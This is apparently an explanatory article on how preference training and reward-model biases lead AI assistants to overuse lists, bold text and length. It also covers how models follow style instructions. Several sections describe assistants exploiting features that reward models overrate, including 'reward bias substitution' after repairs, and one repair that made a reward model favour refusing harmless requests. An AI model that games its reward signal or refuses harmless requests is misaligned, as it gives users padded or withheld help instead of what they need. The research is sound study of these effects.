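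Suppose a model initially uses lists in 30% of its answers, so the odds of a list are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If raters choose the bulleted version 57% of the time, a reward model would learn to give lists a bonus of about 0.3. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds by e^(0.3/0.1), or about 20. The new odds are 8.6, so the model uses lists in about 90% of its answers.

The bonus also leads the model to use lists where it rarely did before. If the starting model uses lists for 2% of casual questions, the same training raises that to 29%.

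Training can make lists more common even when they make the content worse. Suppose the bulleted bread answer gets the bonus of 0.3 but loses 0.2 because its reasoning is less clear. Its net advantage of 0.1 still raises the share of lists from 30% to 54%.

Real training usually stops well before this endpoint. In one experiment, Lamparth and colleagues set β to 0.02, a value at which a bonus of 0.3 would multiply the odds by more than three million at the endpoint. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

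### From six bold headings to eighty

The formula treats a list as either present or absent, but training can also change how much formatting an answer has. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this with bold section headings. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small assistant, either to copy example answers or to prefer one answer to another. For the preference training they used DPO, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

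| Training | Bold sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Copy answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| Copy answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| Copy answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| Prefer 3 sections to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 sections to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 sections to another with 3 | 6.1 |

No preferred answer in these pairs had more than three sections, yet the model learned to write 81 sections and turned almost every word into a heading. It learned from the pairs that more sections were better, but not how many were enough. The last two rows show that DPO does not add headings under every preference.

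This was a deliberately extreme test, because every pair favoured the same feature. Ordinary preference data contains many pairs where the answer with fewer headings wins, which should limit the growth.

### How a reward model learns to like formatting

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) followed formatting from preference data to reward models and then to assistants. The models it studied are now old, but few other studies cover the whole process. The version published in 2025 reports how often preferred and rejected answers in four datasets used bold text or lists.

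| Dataset | Chosen by | Bold: preferred | Bold: rejected | Lists: preferred | Lists: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow | People and AI | 2.4% | 1.7% | 15.0% | 10.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | People | 7.6% | 4.5% | 38.8% | 31.7% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 34.5% | 27.9% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 42.8% | 16.8% | 61.7% | 50.0% |

Preferred answers had more of both features in every dataset. They were also longer and may have been better, so the researchers made 200 matched pairs for each feature by removing it from an answer and leaving the rest unchanged.

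With ties counted as half a win, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with an eager opening, such as "Sure, here are five countries", 88.75% of the time, and the version with a list 75.75% of the time. The list figure is less certain because the paper's breakdown of 44.5% wins, 53% ties and 2.5% losses works out at 71%. On either figure, GPT-4 Turbo often had no preference about lists but hardly ever preferred the plain version.

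Six open preference models varied more. Five chose bold text between 77.5% and 99.25% of the time, while the sixth chose it 37.5% of the time.

Formatting could also reverse GPT-4's preference between two answers. In one example, GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous of two solutions to a problem about a building's shadow, but switched to the other after the researchers added bold text to it. They picked this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

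Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to create a preference. They removed the formatted answers from UltraFeedback and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added a small number of matched pairs in which the formatted version always won, and trained the reward model again. The table shows how often each reward model chose the formatted version in the test pairs.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chose bold text | Chose a list |
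|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A share of 0.7% is only a few hundred pairs. They had such a large effect partly because the researchers had removed every other formatted answer, including those that lost, so nothing else in the data contradicted them. The two versions in each added pair also differed only in formatting. The same pairs would probably matter less in an ordinary dataset, where formatted answers both win and lose.

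### From the reward model to the assistant

A biased reward model can increase formatting without any training. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. When Zhang and colleagues did this with a reward model biased towards bold text and lists, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

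They also used this reward model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had learned only from example answers and rarely used bold text. They compared three methods:

- **Offline DPO:** The model wrote five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst. The researchers then trained the model on all of these pairs.
- **Iterative DPO:** They split the same prompts into three rounds. After each round, the updated model wrote the answers for the next.
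- **PPO:** The model wrote answers throughout training, and the algorithm adjusted it according to their scores. OpenAI used this method for InstructGPT.

| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
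| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Iterative DPO and PPO added far more bold text than offline DPO. In offline DPO, the reward model only compares answers from the starting model, which hardly ever used bold. In the other two methods, it scores answers from the model as it trains. If that model starts to use more bold, the reward model has more answers with bold to score highly, which can increase the use of bold further.

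Under iterative DPO, the odds of bold text rose about a hundredfold, while the odds of a list rose 3.4 times. The reward model's preferences in the matched pairs were similar, at 83% for bold and 80% for lists, so they did not predict this difference.

The AlpacaEval win rate tripled under iterative DPO, while accuracy on school maths rose by less than four points and a coding score stayed about the same. GPT-4 judges the answers in AlpacaEval and tends to rate those with bold text higher, so some of the improvement may be due to formatting. But AlpacaEval mostly tests everyday requests, and the answers to those may also have improved.

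Ordinary preference data can apparently produce habits just as strong as those produced with the planted pairs. Zhang and colleagues also measured two models that other teams had trained from the same starting point, using larger preference datasets without the planted pairs. One used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, and the other used lists in 57.4%.

### Why removing formatted examples wasn't enough

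The simplest repair is to delete every pair with a formatted answer before training the reward model. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, this reduced the reward model's preference on matched pairs from 89% to 49% for bold text and from 92.5% to 52.5% for lists. But it also removed 57% of the training pairs, and the reward model's accuracy fell by roughly four to eight points in each category of RewardBench.

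Filtering the data also didn't stop the habit from growing. Llama 3 8B Instruct already formatted heavily, and it used even more bold text and lists after being trained with a reward model that had learned from filtered data.

The researchers didn't test why, but one likely reason is that they had built the reward model from the same assistant, which had already learned to associate formatting with good answers. Deleting examples from later training doesn't erase that association. The reward model still chose bold text in 57.5% of matched pairs, though with 200 pairs this is only just distinguishable from no preference.

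A reward model can also give formatted answers higher scores without rewarding the formatting itself. If it scores long or thorough answers higher, and those tend to contain lists, then picking the highest-scoring answers will also pick more lists. Comparing matched pairs that differ only in formatting can't detect this, because both versions have the same content.

### Why answers get longer

Answers can grow longer in the same way. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites Singhal and colleagues' finding that preference training increases reward largely by making answers longer. According to Lamparth and colleagues, longer answers are only slightly more common among the preferred answers in some datasets, but training greatly amplifies the difference.

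DPO may add to the problem. It compares the probabilities of whole answers by adding up a term for each token, so a longer answer contributes more terms. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory, explains that if the preferred answers are usually longer, each update pushes the model towards longer answers. A variant called SimPO uses the average per token instead of the total.

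Training without human preferences can also lengthen answers. GRPO, a popular algorithm, has a model write several answers to the same prompt and rewards each one relative to the others. Developers often use it with verifiable rewards, such as automatic checks of maths. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a flaw that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO, which makes answers longer, especially wrong ones.

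AI graders with a checklist can have a similar effect. Lamparth and colleagues describe a case in which 90.2% of the marks were for things an answer should include, and longer answers met more of those criteria. A model can earn these marks by covering every point that might be on the checklist, whether or not the user needs it.

Some of this growth is useful. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to his textbook, Lambert gives the example of Starling Beta, a 2024 model that rose ten places in Chatbot Arena after preference training. Its answers became longer, but he thinks the extra length helped the people rating them. He contrasts it with Alibaba's first Qwen models, whose developers reported that DPO improved human ratings but lowered benchmark scores.

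### What repairs achieve

Besides training on counterfactual examples, researchers have tried changing how a reward model calculates its score. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to give separate scores for quality and formatting. It learned to predict raters' choices from the two scores together, while a penalty discouraged the quality score from rising or falling with the amount of bold text or the number of list items. Developers can discard the formatting score after training.

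The final version of this method reduced the preference for bold text to 50.5% and for lists to 53%. Unlike deletion, it lowered accuracy by at most about one point in any RewardBench category, and it raised accuracy on reasoning by nearly five points. The researchers didn't train an assistant with the repaired reward model, though, so they don't show that its answers would contain less formatting.

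In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) repaired existing reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers before it calculates a score. The researchers averaged the lists for wordy correct answers and for concise correct answers, used the difference between the two averages to identify the component that represents wordiness, and removed that component from each answer's list before scoring it.

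They found that several newer reward models had the opposite of the usual length bias. Their developers had overcorrected for a preference for long answers, so the models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. The repair reduced both kinds of bias, but average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The same method reduced a bias against uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers had lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The method couldn't remove a tendency to agree with users without also reducing useful agreement. The researchers expect it to work poorly on a preference for particular models' writing styles, and they didn't try it on headings, lists or bold text.

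Other methods change how the assistant is trained. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) tested two with iterative DPO. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward shortened answers by only about 1%, and the AlpacaEval score fell from 13.1 to 12.2. Adding a length term to DPO itself shortened answers by about 6% and left the score almost unchanged.

A stronger correction can do more harm. Lamparth and colleagues describe two methods of correcting for length that Bu and colleagues compared in 2025. One balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data. This cut the assistant's answers to 125 tokens, well below the 198 it wrote before preference training, and an AI judge preferred the uncorrected assistant by 45% to 25%. The other method let the value of length depend on the prompt. With this method, answers averaged 228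 tokens, compared with 261 without the correction, and the judge preferred the corrected assistant by 37% to 28%. A correction for lists would probably also need to vary with the prompt.

### When correcting one bias makes another worse

Features of style tend to occur together, so correcting a bias toward one can affect the others. Zhang and colleagues found an early example in OffsetBias, a reward model that another team had made by correcting several biases in an existing one. The correction didn't target formatting, but the preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5% and the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

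Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of shift reward bias substitution. Their explanation is that training still pushes the assistant towards high scores after a repair, so the assistant may exploit another feature that the reward model overrates.

They tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO and subtracting a penalty from the reward for every 100 tokens. They tried penalties of 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. The table gives the average results.

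| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on the trivia questions | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended. But with the larger penalty, the model got far more trivia questions wrong, while its stated confidence rose slightly and became a poorer guide to which answers were right. The multiple-choice test showed no sign of these problems, and they did not occur in training without a penalty.

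Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and already tends to score lower with reward models. This could explain the higher confidence, but it explains the lower accuracy less well. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, and the fall in accuracy accounted for 15 of those 19 added points. The penalty may have damaged the model's open-ended answers in some other way. The researchers didn't check whether the model had started refusing questions, and the accuracy figure for the larger penalty is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

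The experiment shows that a repair can have a serious side effect that a standard test misses. It didn't measure formatting, so it doesn't show that discouraging lists would lead to more bold text or a more confident tone.

They also prove that no score based only on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one. Training leads an assistant to write new answers, which may be unlike those in the fixed set. The same repaired reward model can improve one assistant and harm another that starts with different habits. Developers therefore need to train an assistant with the repaired reward model, or at least use it to select answers, and then check several features of the results.

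Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published repairs, and none came with all the evidence needed to rule out substitution. Five lowered quality in at least one test. Another twelve improved quality, but their developers hadn't checked enough other features.

One repair reduced length bias when tested across all prompts, but not among answers to the same prompt. Huang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much reward models favoured length and subtracted that amount from the scores. When Lamparth and colleagues tested this method across all prompts, the average correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The same-prompt figure matters more because reward models are used to choose between answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues' method reduced that figure to about 0.04, though some of the same researchers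 worked on both papers and were comparing their own method with a rival.

Correcting style bias can also affect safety training. Lamparth and colleagues note that *Patterning in Practice*, which reweighted preference pairs to reduce this bias, made a reward model much worse at one kind of safety question. The model's score on an easy set of these questions fell by 44 percentage points. The method had given less weight to pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the reward model became more likely to favour refusing harmless requests.

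### Whether the results apply to leading assistants

Most of these experiments trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues say they couldn't afford to repeat theirs with a 70-billion-parameter model. A more capable assistant might be better at finding what its reward model overrates. But its developer can also build a better reward model, so it is hard to predict whether the habit would be stronger or weaker.

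The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 switched from paragraphs to labelled lists after preference training, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to small models. But the evidence is a single answer, and post-training can also reduce formatting, as it did in Llama 3.1 8B.

Leading developers also use more kinds of feedback than these experiments did. If a grader follows a specification that calls for prose in casual chats and tables in comparisons, it will reward lists for some prompts and penalize them for others. The assistant would then learn when to use lists rather than learn to use them everywhere.

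When developers choose which version of a model to release, they can also limit a habit that the reward model encourages. According to Lambert, the Olmo 3 team chose a version with better maths, coding and reasoning scores over those that did best on chat benchmarks with AI judges.

By the same formula, if a developer changed the 0.3 bonus for lists to a 0.3 penalty, the model in the first example would use lists in about 2% of its answers instead of 90%. A modest change in training could therefore explain why GPT-4.1 formatted Freeburg's essays heavily and GPT-5.4 didn't format them at all, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about its reward models to confirm this.

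## What happens when a model is told to write differently

A style instruction (an explicit request about formatting, length or tone) can often override even a strong formatting habit from training. In Freeburg's essay test, eleven of twelve models used no formatting when the prompt ruled out markdown. Yet people still complain that ChatGPT uses bullet points after they have asked for paragraphs, as Sam did in the OpenAI forum post *Excessive Bullet Point Formatting Issue in ChatGPT Responses*. Both the test result and the complaints are plausible, because following one request for one essay is easy.

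### Whether models can change their usual format

Telling a model to avoid bullet points reveals little if it would have written in paragraphs anyway. *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with ten models' answers to 910 questions that didn't mention format. On average, each answer had about ten features from a catalogue of 66 that includes section headings, tables and closing summaries.

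The researchers then had GPT-5.4 add formatting requirements to the questions, three at a time. They discarded the easiest of the resulting prompts and kept 5,000. A requirement went against a model's default if it banned a feature the model had used in its original answer or demanded one the model had left out.

Several prompts based on one question often shared a requirement, such as leaving out tables. Gao and colleagues counted a default as corrected only if the model met the requirement in all those prompts. The table gives the results for six of the models.

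| Model | Answers that met all three requirements | One default corrected every time | Three defaults corrected every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 83% | 80% | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | 79% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 78% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66% | 66% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60% | 64% | 22% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 52% | 62% | 21% |

The two columns on corrected defaults understate how often the models follow instructions. Each requirement in the first of those columns appeared in about four prompts on average. A model that met a requirement in 95% of prompts would meet it in all four about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), which is close to Kimi K3's score. When Kimi K3 failed, it broke the requirement in only 1.4 prompts on average, so most of its failures were occasional lapses.

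Defaults had a fairly small effect once the prompt gave an explicit instruction. When Qwen 3.6 27B received one requirement at a time, it met 91.3% of those that agreed with its default and 86.8% of those that went against it. With three at a time, the figures were 87.3% and 84.1%. The model sometimes missed requirements that agreed with its default because they could be quite specific. For example, a model that normally uses headings can still fail to write exactly three.

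*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports a larger gap in programming. Models followed over 99% of instructions that matched their usual way of writing code, but compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower for instructions that conflicted with it.

The ReFormBench scores are estimates. Two AI judges checked the answers and agreed on 88% of their verdicts. The researchers reviewed a sample of the disagreements, but not the cases where both judges agreed. The scores for corrected defaults also aren't strictly comparable between models, because each model had different defaults to correct.

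### How many rules a model can follow

Developers' system prompts can contain dozens of rules about style. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested how well five models followed between 10 and 160 rules while writing a short essay. Five rules that were always present set the word count, the number of paragraphs, the first word and the closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The others required or banned particular words. A program checked each essay, and the table gives the share that followed every rule.

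| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

A model can score zero even if it follows most of its rules. If it followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all of them in fewer than 2% of its essays.

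But the models also became less reliable on individual rules. Given ten rules, Claude Sonnet 5 followed all of them in 94% of essays. With the same reliability per rule, it would have followed all of them in about 60% of essays when given 80, but it never did. Dozens of required words are hard to fit into a short essay, so a long list of simpler rules about tone and layout might be easier to follow.

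Eliav also tested whether it helps to write the rules in markdown, as many developers do. No model followed them reliably better in markdown than in plain text. Qwen 35B did slightly worse with markdown at five of the six list lengths, including by 4.8 percentage points with 160 rules. When Gemini 3.5 Flash was given 40 rules in prose, its compliance rate was 18 percentage points lower than with plain text, often because it printed fragments of its own checking instead of an essay.

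The position of the rules also affected compliance, but the direction of the effect depended on the model. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Developers therefore can't assume a prompt layout that works well for one model will suit another.

Models can struggle to follow even two or three rules if the rules are unusual. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models up to three formatting constraints during a conversation, such as using certain keywords a set number of times. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in 48.4% of the tasks. Most models succeeded about a third as often with three constraints as with one.

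These constraints were deliberately harder than a request for plain paragraphs. Letting Qwen 3.5 27B reason before it answered raised its success rate from 22.3% to 37.6%. Xu and colleagues also tested instructions on qualities such as tone and audience, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best on these. A model that follows formatting rules well may therefore not be the best at adopting a tone. The tone and audience scores are less certain, though, because changing the AI judge moved them by 5 to 9 points.

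### Whether an instruction lasts

Users often give an instruction once and expect the model to follow it for the rest of the conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models do this across 50 turns, each made up of a user's message and the model's answer. It took instructions on format, wording, style and length from real chats and left out those that models usually satisfy without being told. An AI judge checked every answer.

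| When the instructions were given | Average fall in accuracy from first to last answer | Fall for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | Up to 12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |

Accuracy returned to about its initial level whenever the user replaced an old instruction with a new one, but then fell faster than before. This suggests that repeating an instruction could help in a long conversation, although Canaverde and colleagues tested only new instructions.

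Xu and colleagues found no such decline. In their test, ten-turn conversations were no harder than four-turn ones, and models broke early instructions no more often than recent ones. The simplest explanation is that ten turns are too few for the problem to appear. Xu and colleagues also used a strong model to write the earlier answers in advance, whereas the models in SEQUOR continued from their own. If a model breaks an instruction once, the mistake stays in the conversation, and the model may copy it in later answers.

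Tone can drift as well. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested three models over 100 turns with instructions to be cold or sarcastic. The cold versions became warmer and more humanlike, and the sarcastic ones became less hostile, especially those from DeepSeek and OpenAI. In both cases, the models were moving back towards their default tones.

One reason a model stops following a style instruction is that the conversation has become too long. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the oldest messages may drop out when a conversation exceeds it. *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026) describes this happening to Llama 3 8B, which had a window of 8,192 tokens. The model lost the requested style after 36 turns, when the instruction dropped out. Repeating the instruction preserved the style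 but filled the window after 23 turns.

Newer models have much larger context windows, and a limited window can't explain all of the decline in SEQUOR. In one version of that test, every active instruction was at most 15 turns old, yet average accuracy still fell by 27%.

Putting a style request in the system prompt may not stop a model from drifting away from that style. *Style Amnesia* (2025) found that models that talk aloud lose a requested speaking style over several turns, and that system messages didn't help. The result may not apply to written formatting.

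### "Do" and "do not"

About 31% of the prompts in a large collection taken from software code included at least one negative instruction, which tells the model what to avoid (*Prompts in the Wild*, 2026). *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether negative wording makes an instruction harder to follow. The study asked models to answer 100 simple questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words and expressed the requirement in six ways. The table gives the average results for eleven models, where N is the number of words.

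| Instruction | Answers with the right number of words |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

Negative wording lowered compliance in some cases, but two of the five negative versions did about as well as the positive one. Five human annotators judged whether each version required exactly N words, and their judgements were correct at least 90% of the time for every version.

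The position of the number may matter as much as the negative wording. In a further test with nine models, compliance was 54.9% for the original positive instruction and 33.8% for the worst negative one. It was almost as low, at 36.7%, for a positive instruction that put the number at the end ("The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N.").

Negative wording lowered compliance more when the models had to use a particular keyword exactly once. Compliance was 77.4% with a positive instruction, 55.3% with "do not" and 44.3% with "avoid". The most common mistake with "avoid" was to leave the keyword out altogether, as if the instruction had banned the word instead of its repetition. But when the models had to return only correctly structured data in a format called JSON, "avoid" gave the best result, at 20.6%, compared with 13.1% for the positive version.

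These experiments compared different wordings of the same requirement, but positive and negative style instructions rarely ask for the same thing. "Don't use bullet points" still allows a table, headings or a paragraph made of disconnected notes, while "Explain it in two paragraphs" rules out all of these. Positive instructions may therefore work better for style because they give more information, whether or not models have trouble with negatives.

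### When one instruction changes other traits

Developers often use a single adjective to ask for a style, as in "be friendly". In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested what else such an instruction changes. They found style instructions in 125 research papers on conversational agents and chose 13 common features: friendly, polite, caring, empathetic, outgoing, engaging, curious, helpful, informative, efficient, expert, professional and impartial.

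An earlier version of the paper was titled *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*. The current version leaves out "concise", "detailed" and "short" because the researchers kept the answers roughly equal in length so that length wouldn't influence the judge.

Six open models, along with GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, replied to opening messages from everyday conversations and from requests for help with tasks. For each message, an AI judge, gpt-oss-120b, compared answers written with a style instruction to answers written without one. It decided which answer in each pair was friendlier, which was more professional, and so on for all 13 features. If an instruction had no effect on a feature, the judge would choose the styled answer about 50% of the time.

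The instructions generally produced the style they asked for, but they also changed many other features of the writing. On features the instruction hadn't mentioned, the judge's choices were on average 16.6 percentage points away from 50%. In more than half of the combinations, the shift was at least ten points and remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

Many of these changes are unsurprising. An answer that sounds more expert will probably also seem more informative. Cho and colleagues therefore looked for changes that went against the usual relationship between the two words, using a score:

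side effect score = |W − S| × min(|W|, |S|)

W measures how far the judge's choices moved from 50%, and S measures how similar the two words are in meaning compared with the average pair. The researchers put both on comparable scales. The score is zero unless W and S have opposite signs and the change in the judge's choices is statistically significant.

For example, "friendly" and "professional" are more closely related than most pairs, so S is positive, at 1.467. But when Llama 3.1 8B was told to be friendly in everyday conversations, the judge found its answers more professional than the neutral ones only 37.6% of the time, so W is negative, at −0.789. The score is therefore 2.256 × 0.789, or about 1.78.

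In everyday conversations, the highest-scoring side effect for six of the eight models was that telling them to be friendly made them less professional. For task requests, the highest-scoring side effect for four of the eight was that telling them to be professional made them less friendly.

Side effects don't always work in both directions. In everyday conversations, telling models to be helpful made them seem more outgoing, but telling them to be outgoing made them seem less helpful. This may be because a helpful answer often includes friendly offers and follow-up questions, whereas an outgoing answer may consist mostly of sociable talk.

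When told to be friendly, Gemma 4 E4B added words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", along with reassurance and good wishes. When told to sound expert, it added alternatives and unusual cases, which made the main answer harder to find and the response seem less efficient. Because the length was roughly fixed, these additions probably replaced other material. Without a length limit, the model might have kept that material and written a longer answer.

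### Trying to remove the side effects

Cho and colleagues then tried four ways of correcting the highest-scoring side effect for each model and type of conversation:

- **Prompting:** The instruction named both traits, as in "Please be friendly but professional", or asked for one but not the other.
- **Steering:** The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations as it wrote, to push the second trait in the desired direction.
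- **DPO:** They trained the model to prefer answers written with the two-trait instruction to answers written with the original one.
- **Supervised fine-tuning:** They trained the model to copy the answers written with the two-trait instruction.

The table shows how each method changed the judge's choices, in percentage points. It also shows the share of cases where the answers no longer had more of the requested trait than neutral answers did, and the share where the method reversed the side effect.

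| Method | Improvement in the other trait | Side effect reversed | Change in requested trait | Requested trait lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | +28.5 | 87.5% | −13.5 | 12.5% |
| Steering | +19.2 | 50.0% | −21.9 | 41.7% |
| DPO | +29.8 | 50.0% | −26.9 | 58.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +26.6 | 83.3% | −22.1 | 16.7% |

Simply asking for both traits gave the best balance, though the comparison isn't exact because this method was tested on 16 cases and the others on only the 12 involving open models. DPO improved the second trait slightly more on average, but it often removed the style the instruction had asked for.

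The size of the trade-off depended on the traits. Llama 3.1 8B's answers seemed more curious than the neutral ones 87% of the time when it was asked only to be curious, but 67% when it was asked to be informative as well. Gemma 4 E4B showed no such drop. Its answers seemed more expert 60% of the time when it was asked only to be expert, and 61% when it was asked to be efficient as well.

These results depend mainly on one AI judge's idea of each trait. The judge may have associated warmth with a lack of professionalism, although many human readers might do the same. A side effect can also be acceptable, since someone who asks for a friendly chat may be happy for it to sound less professional.

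### Whether a change of style affects accuracy

A style instruction could also make an answer less accurate or complete. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Tailoring Educational Content for Cancer Survivors* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The models summarised patient information on 30 topics, such as fatigue and nutrition, in under 250 words at a US sixth-grade reading level. One prompt didn't specify a format, and the other asked for bullet points. Nine oncology experts evaluated the summaries. The table gives the averages for the three models.

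| | Textual prompt | Bulleted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Within the word limit | 63.3% | 85.0% |
| At the requested reading level | 31.1% | 27.2% |
| Clarity, out of 2 | 1.86 | 1.76 |
| Accuracy, out of 2 | 1.79 | 1.76 |
| Completeness, out of 2 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| Overall quality, out of 10 | 8.94 | 8.93 |

The bulleted prompt kept more summaries within the word limit, but the experts found the textual summaries slightly clearer. That difference was statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy, completeness and overall quality were not. Liu and colleagues conclude that asking for bullet points is likely to produce better educational content, but their quality scores don't support this.

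Even the advantage on length depended on the model. The bulleted prompt raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate from 46.7% to 96.7%, but lowered GPT-4's from 91.7% to 76.7%. The 180 evaluations for each prompt also appear to cover only 90 summaries, each rated by two experts, so they are weaker evidence than evaluations of 180 different summaries would be.

This was a fairly easy test of accuracy, since the models were given the source text. A format could do more harm when a model has to work something out. If it has to state its conclusion first, or fit it into a table cell, it can't use the visible answer to reason its way there. Models that reason before they answer can partly avoid this problem. All the models in ReFormBench reasoned first, but the benchmark measured only whether the format was right, not whether the content was.

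Asking for brevity carries a clearer risk, because a shorter answer usually leaves something out. In the cancer study, completeness scored lowest of the five quality measures, at 1.58 out of 2 overall. Omissions can also make an answer sound more certain. One source text described intimacy with a partner as "probably still important", but GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary left out "probably". This is only one example, and the request for simple language may have contributed as much as the word limit, but it shows that a model can make a claim sound more certain without being asked to sound confident.

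The length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues used in training also made a model less accurate on open trivia questions. Asking for a short answer may not have the same effect, because a request doesn't change the model itself as training does.

Cho and colleagues cite research by Zheng and colleagues (2024) suggesting that telling a model to act as an expert can make it worse at tasks with objectively correct answers, so an expert tone does not necessarily make an answer more accurate.

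### What a user can expect

A user who asks a leading model for two plain paragraphs will usually get them, at least in the next answer. Someone who needs several requirements met at once can also ask the model to check its work. Gao and colleagues tested this with Qwen 3.5 9B. They added the same guidance to all 5,000 prompts, telling the model to identify every requirement, plan a simple structure, leave out anything the user hadn't requested, and correct any mistakes before answering. The share of answers that met all three requirements rose from 52.8% to 65.2%, though a stronger model would have less room to improve.

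Models often don't point out that a user's requests conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on instructions that were impossible to follow in full, such as writing exactly five sentences and at least ten. When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alerted the user most often, but in only 45% of cases. Both models were good at finding conflicts when the researchers asked them to look, so users with a long list of requirements could ask about conflicts first. Newer models may mention them more often without being asked.

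For everyday questions, it probably works best for users to describe the answer they want and name anything it must include. For example, a user who writes "Answer in two short paragraphs, but tell me if you're unsure about anything important" requests a short answer without encouraging the model to leave out important uncertainty. The user may need to repeat the request in a long conversation. Style instructions can't make the model's facts correct, so an answer that follows them exactly still needs the same checking as any other.

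## Whether lists and headings help people understand

Users can usually get bullets or paragraphs by asking for them, and which are easier to understand depends on what the reader is trying to do. Headings may help someone find a price in a long answer but do little for someone trying to see why one pension scheme is riskier than another. Most of the evidence comes from research on textbooks and websites, much of it older than chatbots.

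### Finding a fact

One argument for lists is that people rarely read closely on a screen. *How Users Read on the Web* (Nielsen, 1997) reports that 79% of the people Nielsen and John Morkes tested always scanned a new web page and 16% read it word by word. It recommends highlighted keywords, informative subheadings, bulleted lists and one idea per paragraph.

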